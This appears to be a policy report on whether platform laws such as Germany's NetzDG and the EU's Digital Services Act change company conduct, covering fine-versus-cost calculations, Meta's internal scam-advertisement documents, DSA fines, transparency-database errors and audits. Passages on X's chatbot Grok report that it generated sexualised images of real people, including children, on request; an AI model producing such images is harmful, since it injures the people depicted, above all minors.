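Assuming 200 lawyers and compliance staff at $150,000 each, a $10 million audit, the maximum fee, and 150 to 750 people working on appeals at $40,000 each, compliance would cost Meta roughly $76 million to $100 million a year. That is at most 2% of the more than $5 billion the company said it spent on safety and security in 2021. Even if staff costs were several times higher, the total would still be a small share of that spending. Compliance is too cheap to explain a cut in moderation at a company of Meta's size, though the same audit and filings would take a larger share of a smaller platform's budget.

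Compliance can also displace voluntary work. Meta had published quarterly reports on how it enforced its own rules. It announced in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that from 2026 they would appear only twice a year, to fit the timetable of its legal reports, citing growing regulatory reporting requirements.

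## Whether the expected fine outweighed the cost of compliance

NetzDG gave a company that cared only about money little reason to moderate German posts better. The two best-known fines under the law came to about €7 million over six years, while preventing most exposure to hateful German tweets would have cost Twitter alone about $21 million a year. Fines under the DSA are far larger and reached €550 million in July 2026, but that was less than half a percent of the parent group's yearly revenue. In 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in which employees compared the fines they expected for scam advertisements with the much larger revenue from those advertisements. Taiwan, by contrast, threatened fines larger than Meta's profit there, and Meta complied.

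### The rule

A firm that counts only money will comply with a law when

cost of complying < probability of a fine × (size of the fine + other losses)

The cost of compliance includes any revenue the firm gives up to comply. A firm that gets caught may also suffer losses besides the fine, such as advertisers leaving. Under the DSA, users harmed by a breach can also claim compensation, as *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) notes. The expected penalty is the probability of getting caught multiplied by the fine, and it excludes these other losses.

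*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses illustrative numbers to compare the expected penalty with the cost of compliance under Indian data-protection law. Complying costs a firm 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and the damage to its reputation costs another billion. If the yearly chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes is 15%, breaking the law costs 525 million rupees a year on average, about five times as much as obeying it. The firm would comply at any probability above about 2.9%. On these numbers the fine is already large enough, and whether firms comply depends on the regulator's ability to catch offenders.

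The break-even probability of a fine is the cost of compliance divided by the sum of the fine and the other losses. It is useful because the cost and the maximum fine are often roughly known, while the actual probability is mostly guesswork.

The rule that a firm complies only when the expected fine exceeds the cost of compliance describes what the least scrupulous competent firm would do. Actual firms are less calculating. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), which applies the rule to data-protection fines, points out that firms, like people, are not perfectly rational, and that they may have reasons to obey other than avoiding a fine.

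### Twitter and the German maximum

The $21 million estimate comes from Tonneau and colleagues. At 2022 exchange rates, NetzDG's €50 million maximum was about $53 million. Leaving other losses aside:

break-even probability = $21 million ÷ $53 million ≈ 40% a year

For compliance to break even, Twitter would have had to expect the maximum fine about once every two and a half years, a 40% chance each year. The uncertainty in the cost estimate puts the break-even chance anywhere from 15% to 57%, and assuming one fast reviewer per tweet lowers it to about 6%. Only the extra cost of compliance should count, and Twitter was already paying some German-speaking moderators. So 40% is probably high, but even 6% is a lot for a fine that no company is known to have received.

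Tonneau and colleagues cite a €2 million fine for Facebook in 2019, for under-reporting complaints, and a €5.125 million fine for Telegram in 2022, for having no proper reporting channel and no legal agent in Germany. Facebook's 2019 revenue was about $71 billion, so its fine equalled roughly 15 minutes of revenue. Spread over five networks and the six years in which the deadlines applied, the two fines average about €240,000 per network per year, around one-eightieth of the estimated cost of moderating German tweets properly. A few more fines of the same size would still leave the average far below that cost.

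Both fines punished weak paperwork, so the expected penalty for weak moderation was close to zero.

There may also have been few fines because companies obeyed the law. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter did set up complaint procedures, and a large network that refused would probably have paid more than the average fine. This explanation is plausible for procedures but much weaker for moderation itself, since no company is known to have been fined for the lapses that the 2022 audit found.

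### Fines and open cases under the DSA

The European Commission had issued three DSA fines by 5 December 2026, totalling €870 million.

| Company | Date | Fine | Main reason | Months from formal opening to fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading blue checkmarks and other transparency failures | 24 | Action plan accepted, court challenge pending |
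| Temu | 28 May 2026 | €200 million | Poor assessment of the risk of illegal products | 19 | Action plan accepted |
| AliExpress | 20 July 2026 | €550 million | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of illegal products | 28 | Company had said it would appeal |

None of the three fines concerned the removal of illegal posts. The two largest went to shopping sites, where investigators can buy products and test them. Proving that a platform leaves up too much hate speech is harder. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), a testing organisation posed as customers and found that a very high percentage of the chargers it bought failed basic safety tests.

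AliExpress called its fine "disproportionate" and said it had invested substantial resources in safety (Corder 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, Associated Press). It planned to appeal (Oelofse 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*). X and Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul their fine, and in September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side (U.S. Department of Justice 2026, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*). A Commission spokesman told the Associated Press that the Commission had a solid case and was ready to defend it (Cook and Chan 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

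These fines are large compared with the German ones but small compared with the legal limit of 6% of group revenue. AliExpress's fine was roughly 0.46% of the revenue its owner, Alibaba, reported for the year to March 2025 (about $137 billion). Temu's was roughly 0.42% of the 2024 revenue of its owner, PDD (about $54 billion). Each was about a thirteenth of the limit. X's fine was probably the heaviest relative to the company's size, at about a tenth of a year's advertising income at its 2026 rate, although X has other income and belongs to a larger group.

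The chance of being fined is harder to estimate. The European Commission's official list gives the date it designated each very large service, and the full duties begin four months later. By early December 2026, the services had spent about 76 years in total under those duties. Three fines in that time is about 4% per service per year. All three came in the last twelve months, when about two dozen services were covered, so the rate for those months alone is 12%.

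Both figures include services that the Commission had no reason to pursue. A company that it does pursue is much more likely to be fined. The Commission opened formal proceedings against six services before the end of 2024 and has so far fined all but Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Meta and TikTok have so far avoided fines partly by settling. On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's promises to simplify its reporting and appeal tools legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. TikTok ended cases with commitments in August 2024 and December 2025. Commitments get users a remedy sooner than a court fight would, but they also let a company wait for formal charges, then offer to do what the law already required and pay no fine.

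Several cases remain open. The Commission issued preliminary findings, the formal charges that come before a decision, against TikTok in February, July and November 2026. The latest concern its recommendation feed, and TikTok calls them "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reports. The Commission also issued findings against the pornography sites Pornhub, XNXX and Stripchat in March, and against Meta in April, in July and on 3 December, the last about scam advertisements. Its investigations of Shein, Snapchat and Booking.com, all opened in 2026, have not reached that stage.

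The Commission opened a second investigation of X in January 2026, after users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. More than ten months later, the investigation had not produced a fine. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 sexual images of children that Grok made and X spread. She asks what regulators can achieve on more contested harms if they cannot enforce the law in a case like this.

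A company that ignores a duty saves the cost of complying until the Commission acts, even if it is eventually fined. The cases so far took 19 to 28 months from their formal opening, not counting the time before it, so one fine has to outweigh at least two years of savings.

### What Meta's staff calculated

Most evidence on whether firms weigh expected fines against the cost of compliance is indirect, because firms do not publish their deliberations. The exception is a set of internal Meta documents that Reuters obtained and reported on in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints two of the stories, and Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, carried a third. Bellack's essay on safety budgets draws on these reports.

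Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. They estimated that users saw 15 billion scam advertisements with clear signs of fraud each day, and that these advertisements earned Meta about $7 billion a year. According to a document from November 2024, scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or public figure, earned Meta $3.5 billion every six months.

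Another document treated fines over these advertisements as certain, and expected penalties of up to $1 billion. Even at a probability of 100%, the expected fine did not outweigh the cost of compliance. The November document also concluded that the revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. It recorded that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more strictly.

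Comparing $7 billion with $1 billion overstates the gap somewhat, because other advertisers would buy some of the space at a lower price if Meta blocked the scams. But even if Meta had to pay the $1 billion every year, it would need to recover about 86% of the lost revenue this way for blocking the scams to break even.

According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. If the team had reached that limit by acting only against scams of higher legal risk, it would have removed less than 4% of Meta's revenue from them. Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers also counted toward the limit.

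Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud. Advertisers it suspected with less certainty had to pay more to win ad auctions. The threshold implies that Meta treated blocking an honest advertiser as 19 times as costly as letting a fraudulent one continue (95 ÷ 5). The moderator who deletes a comment unless she is 95% sure it is lawful has the opposite priority. A platform loses almost no revenue when it deletes a comment, but banning an advertiser ends that advertiser's payments.

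After executives presented options to Zuckerberg in October 2024, Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. It would concentrate on countries where it feared regulatory action soon. The expected-penalty rule predicts this focus, which also means that a law can affect spending before it is passed.

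Meta showed with its Chinese advertisers that it could act quickly. In the second half of 2024, a dedicated team cut the share of Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta's sales in China were $18 billion in 2024, so those ten points are worth about $1.8 billion a year. According to a late-2024 document, Meta then asked the team to pause, after a change of strategy and a follow-up from Zuckerberg. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%.

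A firm can also lower the probability of a fine without obeying the law. In Japan, Meta's staff noticed that officials were judging the company by searching its public library of advertisements. The staff ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found, which were only the ones an official was likely to find, until no scams appeared for several days. Japan did not introduce the identity checks Meta feared, and Meta used the tactic in other countries, including in Europe.

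### Meta's reply

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, disputed much of this, saying the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He said the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, and that the true figure, which he declined to give, was lower. Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, he said, and had then spent the money. He denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said Meta had laid people off but had substantially expanded the staff who work on scam advertising, and that the higher auction prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed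 more than 134 million such advertisements so far in 2025.

On China, Stone said that the special team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered anyone to disband it, but had instructed that efforts be redoubled everywhere, including China. He said Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million advertisements from its Chinese partners in 18 months. On Japan, he said it was "disingenuous" to suggest that deleting scams from the library was misleading, because deleting them there also removes them from Meta's platforms. He denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He said identity checks were "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools, and that 70% of Meta's revenue already came from advertisers it considered verified.

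Some of these points are fair. Journalists saw only the documents that somebody chose to give them, and a planning memo can describe an option that managers later dropped. The fall in user reports is weaker evidence, because people who get no answer may stop reporting. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages. The projected fines and the $3.5 billion are not disputed in any of these replies.

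### Taiwan and Singapore

Checking the identity of every advertiser would make it harder for banned fraudsters to return under a new name. Meta's staff estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that turning away unverified advertisers could lose the company up to 4.8% of its total revenue. They thought Meta could introduce the checks in any country within six weeks. Meta chose to introduce them only where the law required it, which by late 2025 was in a few places, including Taiwan and Singapore.

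Taiwan started with a weaker rule, a 2023 law that ordered platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for more time, and regulators agreed. They were dissatisfied with the result and extended the requirement to all advertisers in 2024. Regulators told Meta it would pay $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

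Taiwan's rule gave Meta a financial reason to comply. According to the documents, the rule-breaking advertisements in Taiwan were worth $342 million a year, or 18% of Meta's business there, which implies total sales of about $1.9 billion. Losing 4.8% of those sales would cost $91 million. About 500 fined advertisements a year, at $180,000 each, would cost as much, and Taiwanese officials didn't need a two-year investigation to show that an advertiser was unverified. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations. The total was small because Meta had already changed what it did, which suggests that the threat worked.

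In Meta's own tests, the checks immediately reduced scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%. Taiwan's digital ministry reported falls of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. The ministry's figures cover only those two types, and Taiwan had also built software to scan Meta's advertisements and a portal for public reports. So 29% is the better estimate of what verification did alone, and the rest of the reported fall may come from the other measures or from the way the ministry counted. Singapore's authorities were not satisfied and, after Reuters' inquiries, said they would widen their verification rules.

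When Meta blocked unverified advertisements in Taiwan, its software showed many of them more often in the other countries the advertisers had selected. Staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move with it. Meta recovered much of its lost income this way. The documents contain no estimate of how much of the harm moved.

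This would mislead anyone who compared Taiwan with a neighbour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Taiwan and Malaysia each start with 100 scam advertisements, and that Taiwan's fall to 71 but 20 of the lost 29 reappear in Malaysia. A difference-in-differences comparison would attribute a fall of 49 to the law, because advertisements rose in Malaysia, although the total across the two countries fell by only 9. In Germany and Austria the spillover probably went in the opposite direction and made the law look weaker than it was.

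Fines do not fully explain why firms verify advertisers. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and by 2025 it said it had covered more than 90%, although few governments required it. Meta sold similar advertising under much the same laws but made a different choice. Either Google's costs were lower, or it valued the trust of users and advertisers more, as Bickert's argument would suggest. Meta's staff saw that Google's choice affected Meta too, writing in November 2024 that it was "recalibrating industry and regulatory expectations".

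### Meta under a 6% fine

The charges of 3 December 2026 give this question practical importance. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission lists advertiser verification as one way Meta could deal with scam advertisements, and warns of a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them.

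The calculation below uses Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion and the upper end of its staff's estimate of lost income. It assumes that the EU brings in a fifth of Meta's revenue and would account for a fifth of the set-up cost.

| | Checks worldwide | Checks in the EU only |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | $2.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Revenue lost each year | $7.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Cost in the first year | $9.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
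| Maximum DSA fine | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Break-even chance of the maximum fine | 100% | 20% |

If Meta had to verify advertisers everywhere, a fine at the legal maximum would only just match the first year's cost, even if the fine were certain. If Meta can verify them in the EU alone, a one-in-five chance of that fine is enough to match the cost. The difference arises because the Commission calculates the fine on worldwide revenue, while Meta bears the cost of complying only where the law applies. A smaller EU share of revenue therefore makes compliance more worthwhile. The break-even chance roughly equals that share, so it is about 15% if the EU accounts for 15% of revenue and about 25% if it accounts for 25%.

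The EU figure applies to Meta because it can treat advertisers differently in each country. A company that could make a product safer only by changing it for everyone would fall in the worldwide column. Showing the blocked advertisements in other countries would lower the EU figure further. If Meta won back half the lost revenue this way, the first-year cost would be about $1.2 billion and the break-even chance 12%. The law would then look cheap to obey partly because the scams were being shown to people in other countries.

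By contrast, two corrections weaken the financial case for compliance. The Commission opened its case in April 2024 and took 31 months to reach preliminary findings. Over that time, EU-only checks would have cost Meta about $4.5 billion, so early compliance would have been worthwhile only if the probability of a single maximum fine at the end were at least about 46%. The Commission has also never imposed a fine near the maximum. A fine at the share of turnover that Temu and AliExpress paid would cost Meta about $700 million to $750 million, in line with the guess by Meta's own staff of up to $1 billion. Even if that fine were certain, it would cost Meta less than one year of verifying European advertisers.

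Meta's incentive changes if it still refuses to act after the Commission's final decision. The Commission could then impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover, or about $22 million a day, while EU checks would cost Meta about $4 million a day in lost revenue. A daily penalty of about 1% would be enough to make compliance cheaper. If Meta considered only money, it would therefore hold out during the investigation and comply after the order, much as its staff's "reactive only" approach to verification implies.

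Liability to victims would put pressure on Meta sooner than a fine, because it would grow with every scam and would not depend on the Commission finishing a case. An internal analysis estimated that rules making Meta liable for users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is more than four times the estimated first-year cost of verifying every advertiser in the EU.

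## Whether mandatory reports and audits changed conduct

Publishing a figure is easy for a company, so a reporting duty can change its behavior only if somebody uses the figure to put pressure on it. Advertisers, journalists and regulators could do that if they could trust the numbers and compare companies, but under NetzDG and the DSA they mostly could not. Outside audits seem to have prompted some fixes to complaint handling and terms of service. But in the clearest cases of a company changing a product, the European Commission had already opened an investigation.

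### What the German figures measured

As Heldt argued, the half-yearly reports were no use for judging NetzDG because what counted as a complaint differed between companies. In the first half of 2018, users reported 126 items to YouTube and 155 to Twitter for every one they reported through Facebook's hard-to-find form. The Act required a procedure that was "easily recognisable, directly accessible and permanently available", but its official explanation did not describe how such a procedure should look on a screen and left the design to the companies.

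A company could even gain from making its complaint form hard to find. It would handle fewer complaints and publish a lower total, which a casual reader may take as a sign that it hosts less illegal content. Facebook's 2019 fine could not recover the complaints that users had never made.

Meta's reporting tools were still in dispute in October 2025, when the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram gave users no simple way to report illegal content. In November 2026 the Commission made Meta's commitments binding, including a reporting tool that users can reach in two clicks, according to GeekRadar's *The EU wants Meta to tackle scam ads* (2026). Facebook's oddly low complaint count had been public since 2018, but Meta promised the new tool only during an investigation.

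### What a statement of reasons contains

The DSA requires a record of each decision as well as totals. The public EU database of these statements of reasons opened in September 2023, and each record, which leaves out personal data, is a form that covers:

- the restriction, which can apply to a post's visibility, to payments, to the service or to the whole account;
- the ground, meaning that the item was either illegal or against the platform's terms;
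- the category of harm, from a fixed list, with optional keywords for more detail;
- the type of content, with the dates of the post and of the decision;
- what prompted the decision, such as a user's notice or the company's own checks;
- the use of software, with separate entries for detecting the item and for deciding what to do about it.

The record does not include the post itself, so researchers can count and compare decisions but cannot judge whether any single decision was right.

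Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. Every platform except X cited its own terms as the ground in more than 99% of cases. Five of the eight chose "scope of platform service" more often than any other category. This is the category that ITIF criticised, and it covers nudity, age limits, language requirements and banned goods. YouTube added a keyword to about 83% of its records, and the keyword was always "other". No platform filled in the optional field for the post's language, although they all need that information to moderate and to sell advertising.

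X's records were the strangest. In the database, X declared that software had played no part in any of its 466,000 decisions. In its transparency report for an overlapping period, it attributed 74.3% of its actions on accounts and 36.5% of its actions on posts to automated means. X also labelled 99.8% of its items in the database as "synthetic media", meaning content made with AI, and dated every decision to the day the item appeared. This looks more like carelessness than concealment, because X published the contradictory figures itself. But anyone who relied on the database alone would have concluded that X checked everything by hand.

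### The first standard reports

The Commission's standard templates were supposed to fix much of this. Trujillo and colleagues compared each company's first report under the templates, covering the second half of 2025, with the records it had filed in the database. All eight platforms still had significant errors or gaps. The table shows, in millions, the decisions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms. The two columns should roughly match.

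| Platform | In the EU database | In the company's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 | 171.8 |
| TikTok | 169.2 | 258.7 |
| Pinterest | 168.6 | 184.3 |
| Instagram | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Snapchat | 0.7 | 19.8 |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 | 30.0 |
| LinkedIn | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| X | none | 20.9 |

Part of the gap may be lawful. The Act does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive bulk advertising, and platforms remove a lot of spam. In X's first report, 95% of its actions on accounts concerned spam and manipulation. But the exemption cannot explain why Facebook filed more records in the database than it reported, or why Snapchat had 1.76 million decisions prompted by notices of illegal content in the database and only 2,961 in its report.

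Some companies also filed late, although the Act requires them to file "without undue delay". The median delay between a decision and its record was 30.9 days at X and 17.6 days at TikTok, while LinkedIn and Snapchat filed on the same day. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period. Both X and TikTok were slower than in 2023, despite two years of practice and an open investigation of X. In 2023, X filed on the day of the decision after a late start, and TikTok's average delay never rose above eight days.

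The new templates also require companies to report their moderation software's accuracy (the share of all its judgments that are right), precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking items that it catches), which the public could rarely see before. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. Both can be true because hardly any posts break the rules. If one post in 20,000 did, software that missed half of them would still be right about 99.9975% of all posts. Recall is therefore more informative than accuracy, and Facebook's recall suggests that its software misses nearly half of rule-breaking posts.

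YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and comments, which would mean that its software catches 15 of every 10,000 items that break the rules. This is hard to believe, because YouTube also reported 30 million decisions on its own initiative in the same six months. It probably made a mistake or used a different definition. It also reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that companies use software to check the files for errors before publishing them, which would cost little and remove many of the formatting errors.

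The researchers also scored each company's reporting from 1 to 5. X scored 1 for its database records but 4.67 for its transparency report, tying with Facebook and Instagram for the highest report score. They suspect that separate teams produce X's database records and its report. If so, a polished report mainly shows that X has a competent reporting team and is little evidence of how well it moderates.

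### An election as a test

The European Parliament elections of June 2024 let researchers check platforms' yearly risk assessments against the database. In the assessments, platforms described measures to protect the vote, and Facebook, Instagram and YouTube described the most. If those measures changed moderation much, the change should appear in the database.

Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024, before and after the vote. They found no meaningful change in how much the platforms moderated or how they did it, and found that the faults of the database's first months had persisted.

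The study suggests that either the platforms adjusted very little or the records are too coarse to show what they did. A fact-check label or a link to an official voting site would not appear as a removal, and if a platform filed election falsehoods under a broad category, any change would be hidden in a much larger total. The public database has more than a billion records, but they cannot show which explanation is right or whether companies did what they said.

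### Auditors that the companies choose

Researchers had long doubted that platforms' own figures were accurate and complete, and Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that they had called for someone to verify them. The DSA requires yearly audits to address these doubts, although each company chooses its own auditor.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that the share of positive opinions on individual obligations rose from 72% to 79% in the second round of audits, while the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG is one of the auditors.

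The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. In both years the positive, partly positive and negative shares add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. Four of the 23 services were new to auditing, so the two rounds do not cover the same services. Auditors gave 19 of the 23 services a negative overall opinion, about the same proportion as the year before (16 of 19).

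The averages also hide a decline in areas that matter to users. Companies did better at explaining their recommendation systems, and auditors gave no negative opinions there. But negative opinions became more common on the handling of appeals and on work with trusted flaggers, the specialist organisations whose reports platforms must treat first. The most common failure was in telling people promptly what the company had decided about a report and how to challenge the decision, which drew a negative opinion in 43% of audit reports. HateAid's staff encountered the same problem at YouTube.

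Audits seem to have prompted some repairs. Some auditors noted faults that a company had fixed during the audit year, and several platforms added contact points or support for more languages in that time. These changes help users, and a company that expects an audit has a reason to make them. But they cost little, and few affect what people see on the platform.

Auditors have rarely judged whether a platform is safe. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed the first 19 audit reports, 17 of which came from Deloitte, EY or KPMG. On the duties to assess and reduce risk, auditors mostly checked whether the company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no benchmark for how much risk is acceptable, so auditors largely judged companies against standards the companies had set. DSA Observatory's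 *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also found compliance benchmarks that the platforms had defined themselves.

In its audit of X, FTI Consulting gave the only negative opinions on risk management in the first round. It found that X had not properly assessed how its content recommendations, moderation and advertising contributed to risk. X said it had separately assessed its use of data but failed to produce the assessment. It declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. X hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round.

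BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, to give no opinion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. The Commission may hold evidence the auditor has not seen, and an auditor whose opinion later proves wrong could face legal trouble. BDO followed the advice and gave no opinion on the duties on which FTI had failed X. In the first round, auditors had also given no opinion on risk management at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok for this reason. Under this practice, companies receive no outside opinion on the duties where the Commission already has doubts, and a company can escape a critical auditor by replacing it.

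Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after FTI rated it non-compliant on protecting minors, but disregarded that finding. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that checks would push people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rejected this reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant for the second year in a row. Auditors cannot impose fines, so a negative opinion has little effect unless the Commission acts on it.

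A positive audit opinion is not much more informative. Stripchat was the only service with a fully positive audit in 2025, and a few months later it was one of the pornography sites that received preliminary findings from the Commission.

### Risks on paper

Scam advertisements on Meta's platforms are the best example of a risk that a company reported every year without bringing it under control. The European Commission preliminarily found in December 2026 that Meta had identified this risk, but that the risk "remained largely unchanged" over the first four yearly risk reports for Facebook and Instagram. Meta rejects the findings.

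The Commission also says Meta did not properly assess how severe or how likely the harm was. By late 2024, Meta's staff had estimated how many scam advertisements users saw each day and how much the company earned from them, according to the documents that Reuters obtained. If both accounts are right, Meta knew far more about the risk than it used in its legally required assessment, and the duty to report did not make the company use its best information.

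A company can also describe a loosening of its rules in the law's own terms. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) compares the 2025 risk reports with the previous year's. Meta, which had relaxed its rules on hateful speech in early 2025, told regulators that it had assessed the risks first and put "reasonable, proportionate, and effective mitigations" in place, a phrase that echoes the Act. In HateAid's tests that year, Facebook removed a smaller share of illegal posts. YouTube did not mention that it had dropped gender identity from its hate speech policy, and X blacked out many of its moderation figures. Bernard warns that companies may have left some things out only for brevity, but concludes that outsiders cannot audit the reports because no company fully explains its data and calculations.

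X's 2026 report shows how a company can assess a risk without looking at its own product. In it, X acknowledges that AI features make it cheaper to produce fake intimate images. But according to Scott and Jahangir, the report treats the risk as coming mostly from images made elsewhere. At the time, the Commission was investigating X over images made by its own chatbot, Grok. Vergnolle argues that the risk-assessment duty should have helped prevent the Grok scandal.

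According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*, an official study reached a more favourable conclusion, that the platforms' countermeasures were effective overall. It cited better moderation systems, better screening of content for minors and first adjustments to algorithms. These are changes in what the platforms did, and harm could have stayed the same despite them. On elections, Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compared the first two rounds of risk reports and found that they still lacked measurable evidence.

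### Which products changed

The strongest sign that the reporting cycle influences companies is in child protection. The Commission published guidelines on this in July 2025, and most companies compared their practices with the guidelines in their 2026 reports, which they had not done a year earlier. Meta wrote that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines. Snapchat added two risks to its list: children under 13 using the service and criminals recruiting children through it.

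Naming a risk can be the first step towards reducing it, because a compliance team can then ask a product team what it has done about it. But neither statement shows that fewer under-13s have accounts. Seven months before the reports came out, the European Commission (2026) preliminarily found that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. Meta may have changed its products since then. To show that a change reduced the number of underage accounts, Meta would have to publish estimates made by the same method before and after it.

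TikTok's figures on AI-generated videos have a similar gap. It reported labelling 75.7 million of them in the year to March 2026, about 70% automatically. Without an estimate of how many such videos users uploaded, the share that TikTok labelled is unknown.

The changes that users could notice followed enforcement. In 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite Rewards, which gave people points for watching and liking videos, without first assessing the risk of addiction. The Commission opened a case within weeks, and TikTok withdrew the programme from the EU. The two-click reporting tool also resulted from a case. In both cases, the Commission could enforce a definite procedural duty, which is easier than proving that a design harms people.

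The Commission also uses risk reports as evidence in enforcement. Its April 2026 findings on underage users drew on Meta's risk reports, and when it opened a case about TikTok's role in Romania's presidential election, it cited TikTok's assessments from 2023 and 2024. This makes the reports more useful to the public, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep damaging detail out of them. The Commission's €200 million fine on Temu for an inadequate assessment, however, gives companies a reason not to leave out too much. A sensible company would respond to both pressures by listing many general risks and describing its countermeasures favourably.

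Temu's case may show whether a better assessment leads to safer products. In October 2026 the Commission accepted an action plan in which Temu promises a risk analysis specific to its own platform, "reliable metrics" of whether its measures work, and a review of whether its recommendations spread illegal goods (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, 2026). Three weeks later the Commission preliminarily found that Temu was also failing to stop the sale of illegal and unsafe products (Euronews, *EU preliminarily finds Temu broke rules on illegal and unsafe products*, 2026). Temu's interim assessment is due in late February 2027. If the Commission publishes it, investigators could buy another batch of chargers and compare the number that fail with the company's metrics.

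## Whether voluntary pledges lasted without a law

Platforms kept some of their voluntary pledges for years, though rarely at the level they had once reached. After four companies signed a European code on hate speech in 2016, the share of reported posts that platforms removed rose from 28% to about 70% by the end of 2017, though Germany was preparing its hate speech law, NetzDG, in those same months. By 2022 the share had fallen to 64%. Several large platforms withdrew from parts of a second code, on disinformation, before it gained legal weight in 2025. The best evidence for voluntary action comes from scanning for images of child abuse, which companies did for years without a legal duty. In Europe this scanning shrank in 2020 when privacy law put its legality in doubt. When the doubt returned in 2026, four large companies said they would continue.

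### The hate speech code

Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and LinkedIn were among the companies that later joined the four founders of the May 2016 code (Pingen, 2021, *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*).

The European Commission tested seven times whether the companies kept their promise to review most valid notices within 24 hours. In each round, charities and a few public bodies spent about six weeks reporting posts they considered illegal under national hate speech laws, and noted how each company responded and how quickly. In the last round, 36 organisations from 21 countries sent 3,634 reports. The rounded results below come from the Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) and its factsheets on the earlier rounds.

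| Test | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed, all platforms | Removed, Facebook | Removed, YouTube | Removed, Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28% | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| Spring 2017 | 51% | 59% | 67% | 66% | 37% |
| Late 2017 | 82% | 70% | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| Late 2018 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 85% | 44% |
| Late 2019 | 90% | 71% | 88% | 80% | 36% |
| Spring 2021 | 81% | 63% | 70% | 59% | 50% |
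| Spring 2022 | 64% | 64% | 69% | 90% | 45% |

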